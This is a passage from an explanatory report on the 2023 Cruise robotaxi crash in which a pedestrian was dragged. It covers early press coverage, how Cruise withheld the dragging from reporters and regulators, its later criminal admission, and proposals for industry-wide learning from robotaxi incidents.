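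Waymo, another robotaxi company, followed something like the sequence Koopman recommends after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The child had walked to the curb herself and reported minor injuries. One crash does not show that Waymo's cars always wait, and Waymo's *What to do after a collision* says a car "may continue driving to reach a safe spot to stop".

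Detecting a person on the ground beside a car remained difficult after Cruise's recall. On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covered 270 vehicles and explained that a stopped or barely moving car could lose track of somebody lying right beside it. Zoox said that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, which should protect people after collisions at higher speeds. A rule to wait for a human after every collision would have kept the robotaxi still only if its software had registered the scooter's impact as a collision.

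## What did the first press reports say, and how did the dragging become public?

The first stories about the crash blamed the Cruise vehicle alone. By the morning of October 3, 2023, journalists were reporting that two cars were involved, but Cruise had not told them that its car had moved again with the woman underneath it. Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, citing a city politician. Cruise described it publicly on October 24, the day the California DMV suspended its driverless permits.

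### From one car to two

The San Francisco Fire Department wrote in a news release that rescuers had found "an adult female pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle". The release did not mention the Nissan. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) made public, the earliest articles did not either. The lawyers thought the department's statements had contributed to those stories. But they put one of the statements at 7:30 a.m. on October 3, after Cruise had spent most of the night fighting the coverage, so that statement, at least, could not have started it.

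The omission is understandable, because the Nissan had left by the time the crews arrived. Even the police said only that another vehicle "may have been initially involved", Graff reports in *San Francisco FFs rescue woman pinned under self-driving car*.

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second recording from the car that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. At 10:04 p.m., staff slowed this down to make a 21-second clip, which Quinn Emanuel calls the Media Video. They showed it to news outlets one at a time over a shared screen, but would not release it.

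At 12:53 a.m., Cruise posted a statement saying that a human-driven car had hit the pedestrian and "launched" her in front of the Cruise vehicle, which "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". It also said that the other driver had fled and that Cruise had kept its car in place at the request of the police. All of this was true, but the statement left out that the car had first dragged her 20 feet, and readers had no reason to suspect it.

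The statement led CBS News to update its report to open with the hit-and-run driver, although the report still cited authorities as saying that the Cruise vehicle "did not stop fast enough". Cruise later counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its highest spike for any incident.

### The stories of October 3

CNN's *A woman was found trapped under a driverless car*, by Rose, Miracle and Kopp, described the footage in unusual detail. It correctly reported that the Nissan had hit the woman first and that both cars had the right of way. The reporters thought she had tried to cross the Nissan's lane before it reached her, but Exponent found that she had paused there. They also wrote that the Cruise vehicle braked as soon as she landed and "then stopped on top of her". In fact, the software took half a second to command the brakes, and the car came to rest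 only after dragging her.

A CNBC story, republished by NBC Bay Area as *San Francisco woman trapped under autonomous Cruise vehicle after being struck*, stated as fact that the car "came to an immediate stop after the impact". It also wrongly suggested that the woman had been outside a marked crosswalk.

ABC News handled the same claim more carefully. Deliso (2023), in *Woman gets pinned under driverless car after being hit by other vehicle*, attributed the "complete stop" to Cruise and described the footage only until the woman landed in the car's path. Readers got the same false impression, but they could tell it came from Cruise. The Los Angeles Times relied on official releases and Cruise's public statement. It attributed the order of the two collisions to Cruise and did not say whether the car stopped immediately.

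Reporters probably learned that the car had stopped from Cruise's written notes rather than the footage. Quinn Emanuel describes the Media Video as ending just before the impact in one passage and at the impact in another. Either way, the clip ended before the car stopped. Showing the stop without the restart would have required a very precise cut, since the two were a twentieth of a second apart.

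Captain Schorr of the fire department said the car had stopped once it sensed something under its rear axle, according to InsideEVs' *Woman Critically Injured After Being Hit By Car, Then Run Over*. His account was mistaken but close to what had happened. The woman's body did stop the car, but only by making a wheel slip.

SFist's *Driver Strikes Pedestrian Near Fifth and Market* (2023) raised the question of whether the car should have reacted differently to a person underneath it. Cruise officials told Howland, Johns and Phan (2023) of ABC7 News that the car had operated as designed. An industry analyst told the same reporters that a driverless car most likely could not have avoided the collision, which was the only part of the crash that had been in the news.

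### What Cruise knew by morning

At 12:16 a.m., Cruise's communications staff drafted background points for reporters, including that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel found that the staff did not yet know the car had moved again. The statement was literally true, because the car did stop briefly, but readers would have concluded that it stayed there.

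A Cruise contractor at the scene had already seen signs of the dragging. He noticed blood and pieces of skin two or three car lengths from where the car ended up, and took more than 100 photos and videos. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the material to the usual Slack messaging channel, and he took this as a way to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened that database starting at 5:11 a.m., but its records do not show who looked at the pictures.

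The Full Video, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m. It runs for 45 seconds and combines nine camera views, without sound. Nobody at Cruise received an alert about it until 6:28 a.m., after the rest of the car's data had uploaded.

Before then, Wood, the systems integrity director, had worked out what happened from the data sent to remote assistance. At 3:45 a.m., he posted in the Slack channel for the crash, which had 77 employees, that the car had driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved. "I believe so," Wood replied. Two employees recalled some talk of the movement earlier in the night, but Quinn Emanuel could not verify this and thought the weight of the evidence was against it.

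More than 100 people discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m. At 6:25, chief operating officer West messaged six other senior leaders, including chief executive Vogt, about the movement. In reply, Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position.

The senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to amend the company's statement. One person told Quinn Emanuel this was because "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". In a message about the meeting, an employee described the leaders as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

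Staff kept showing the Media Video well into that afternoon, including to CBS News and SFGate. They also kept giving out the "complete stop" line, and Quinn Emanuel cites stories by CNBC, ABC News and Engadget as examples of its use. Cruise dropped the line on October 13, when one of its lawyers objected.

### Cruise's reasons

Cruise's leaders mainly wanted to correct the false account of who had hit the woman first. David Estrada, who ran government affairs, called the early footage "exonerating", and his colleague Prashanthi Raman wrote that the company was "under siege". Their complaint was legitimate, and it helps explain the statement of 12:53 a.m. It is a much weaker explanation for the decision six hours later not to mention the dragging, because Cruise had already published the correction and adding a sentence about the dragging would not have undone it.

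Vogt also wanted to spare viewers the sight of the woman's injuries. Employees recalled that he favored showing only a four-second clip of the Nissan hitting her. Sparing viewers is a good reason to hold back footage, but it does not justify leaving a fact out of a written statement.

Cruise's head of communications, Aaron McLear, thought the dragging was not material to showing that the Nissan had hit her first, and he wanted to avoid starting another news cycle. He later wrote that Cruise had told its regulators everything and had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith objects that the company had already shared something with the press, and calls its uncorrected statement "a lie by omission". Smith's argument is stronger, because Cruise could have declined to comment, but its staff were still giving out a claim that its own engineers had contradicted.

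### How the dragging came out

Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter on October 4 that the Cruise vehicle had "dragged" the victim "an additional 20 or more feet". Quinn Emanuel does not say how Peskin knew. City transport, police and fire officials had watched the Full Video the previous afternoon, so one of them may have been his source. Some of Cruise's own government affairs staff had worried that the transport agency would leak the video.

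On October 5, the reporter put Peskin's account to Cruise and asked to see the video in person so he could check it against the company's claim that the robotaxi had come to a complete stop. Cruise chose not to respond to the allegation. It changed its standard reply to say that it was no longer sharing video and had nothing to add to its original statement.

Forbes published the story on October 6 under the headline "Cruise Robotaxi Dragged Woman 20 feet In Recent Accident, Local Politician Says". Quinn Emanuel believes this was the first public report of the dragging. The headline was accurate, but it relied on Peskin's account, and Cruise had declined to confirm it.

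The California DMV (2023) officially confirmed the dragging in its suspension order of October 24. It stated that the video it had seen on October 3 ended at the car's first stop and that it had learned of the later movement from another agency. A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that this agency was NHTSA.

Vogt published a blog post 21 minutes after the order, acknowledging that the car had pulled the woman forward about 20 feet. Some coverage then treated the dragging as new. Jalopnik's *Cruise Didn't Tell Anyone That A Woman Was Dragged 20 Feet* credited the DMV with revealing it, although Forbes had reported it 18 days earlier. The headline was also exaggerated, because Cruise had discussed the dragging with city officials. But Jalopnik had reason to feel misled, since it was among the outlets that had received the "complete stop" line.

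### What officials saw

Cruise held four briefings for officials on October 3. It planned to play the Full Video, let it "speak for itself", and answer any questions. In a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it with the regulators.

Wood played the video from his home computer, and the connection kept failing. At the NHTSA briefing, the video cut out before the car started moving again, according to a message from a Cruise lawyer who was there. Two regulators remarked at the end that the video was worth a thousand words. Cruise sent the regulators the full file at 1:40 p.m.

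Whether the DMV saw the Full Video is still in dispute. Most of the Cruise staff at that briefing recalled that Wood had played it, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV that he had not. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Cruise did not send the DMV a copy until October 13.

The connection worked for the last briefing of the day, with the city's transport, police and fire officials. An official quickly asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Wood replayed the video, perhaps half a dozen times, and Cruise's staff confirmed that the car had moved with the woman under it. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing the video for the first time, and one compared the car's restart to a "jolt of lightning". Officials who could clearly see the whole recording noticed the movement, but when the connection failed, playing the video without describing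 the movement was a poor way to disclose it.

Federal rules also required Cruise to send NHTSA a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and a lawyer revised it. Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m. on October 3 with no mention of the second movement. In its 10-day report, Cruise repeated the narrative and stated that there were no updates. It added the movement to its 30-day report on November 3, after GM urged it to.

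### Was it deliberate?

In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the Full Video to NHTSA within hours and openly discussed the dragging with city officials, who could easily have told the DMV. Against this, one interviewee had heard that a participant in the DMV briefing said afterward, "we dodged a bullet". The lawyers reasoned that relief after the meeting did not prove an earlier plan to deceive.

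In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the federal crime of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to the terms. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program and report to prosecutors every year for three years. NHTSA had separately fined it $1.5 million that September for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

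Quinn Emanuel's finding covers Cruise's dealings with all its regulators, but means only that the lawyers found no proof of intent. The criminal charge concerns only the written report to NHTSA, which Cruise left uncorrected in its 10-day filing. It does not cover what Cruise told the press or the DMV, and prosecutors accepted that technical difficulties had kept the dragging from appearing on screen at the NHTSA briefing.

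The two accounts still conflict over the written report. Quinn Emanuel blamed an uninformed paralegal, weak supervision and lawyers who misunderstood the reporting rule, whereas Cruise later admitted intending to influence the investigation. The admission deserves more weight because Cruise made it against its own interest, after a criminal investigation in which it provided witnesses and some privileged documents to the government. But a company may accept wording in a settlement that it would contest at trial, and the prosecutors' announcement does not identify anyone who personally intended to influence the investigation.

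The finding and the charge leave open whether Cruise deliberately misled the public. Smith thinks it did, at least from some point on October 3, and he accuses Quinn Emanuel of "pulling its punches" in its conclusion about the press. The firm called Cruise's conduct toward reporters "untrue and inappropriate" and considered the outlets' complaints legitimate, but it attributed the conduct to a failure to understand the importance of public trust. The decision at 6:45 a.m. supports Smith's view, because Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, discussed correcting the statement and chose not to.

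Smith also objects to Quinn Emanuel's advice that Cruise "restore" trust, because it assumes the company had earned that trust. But he argues that saying only that a driverless car dragged a pedestrian is as incomplete as Cruise's first statement, because it leaves out the human driver who hit her and fled.

### Learning from other companies' crashes

Cruise's recall changed only Cruise's software. Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Summer 2026) that the crash should have led to checks across the whole industry. Eight months after the Cruise crash, he writes, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, which hooked onto it. The car tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along and scraping five parked vehicles. He also cites federal records of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

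Bauranov's model is aviation. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, airline pilots around the world had to train for high-altitude stalls, and other manufacturers tested their own speed sensors in icy conditions. Bauranov wants NHTSA to have a similar power over robotaxis. When one company's car behaved dangerously, the agency would describe the behavior and set a deadline for every operator to test for and fix it, without dictating how they wrote their software. He also proposes shared categories for incidents, reporting of near misses, and independent public analysis of the most serious cases. He calls the goal "zero repeats", since zero crashes is unrealistic.

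The Waymo example shows that pulling over after an impact can go wrong in another company's car. Bauranov gives no rate for such events, so his article cannot show whether they are becoming more or less common per mile. A directive to all operators would also depend on the regulator learning what a car had done. Cruise was already required to describe what happened after a crash, and it left out the dragging twice. Of Bauranov's proposals, independent analysis best fits this case, provided that investigators get the recordings directly rather than relying on the company's summary.
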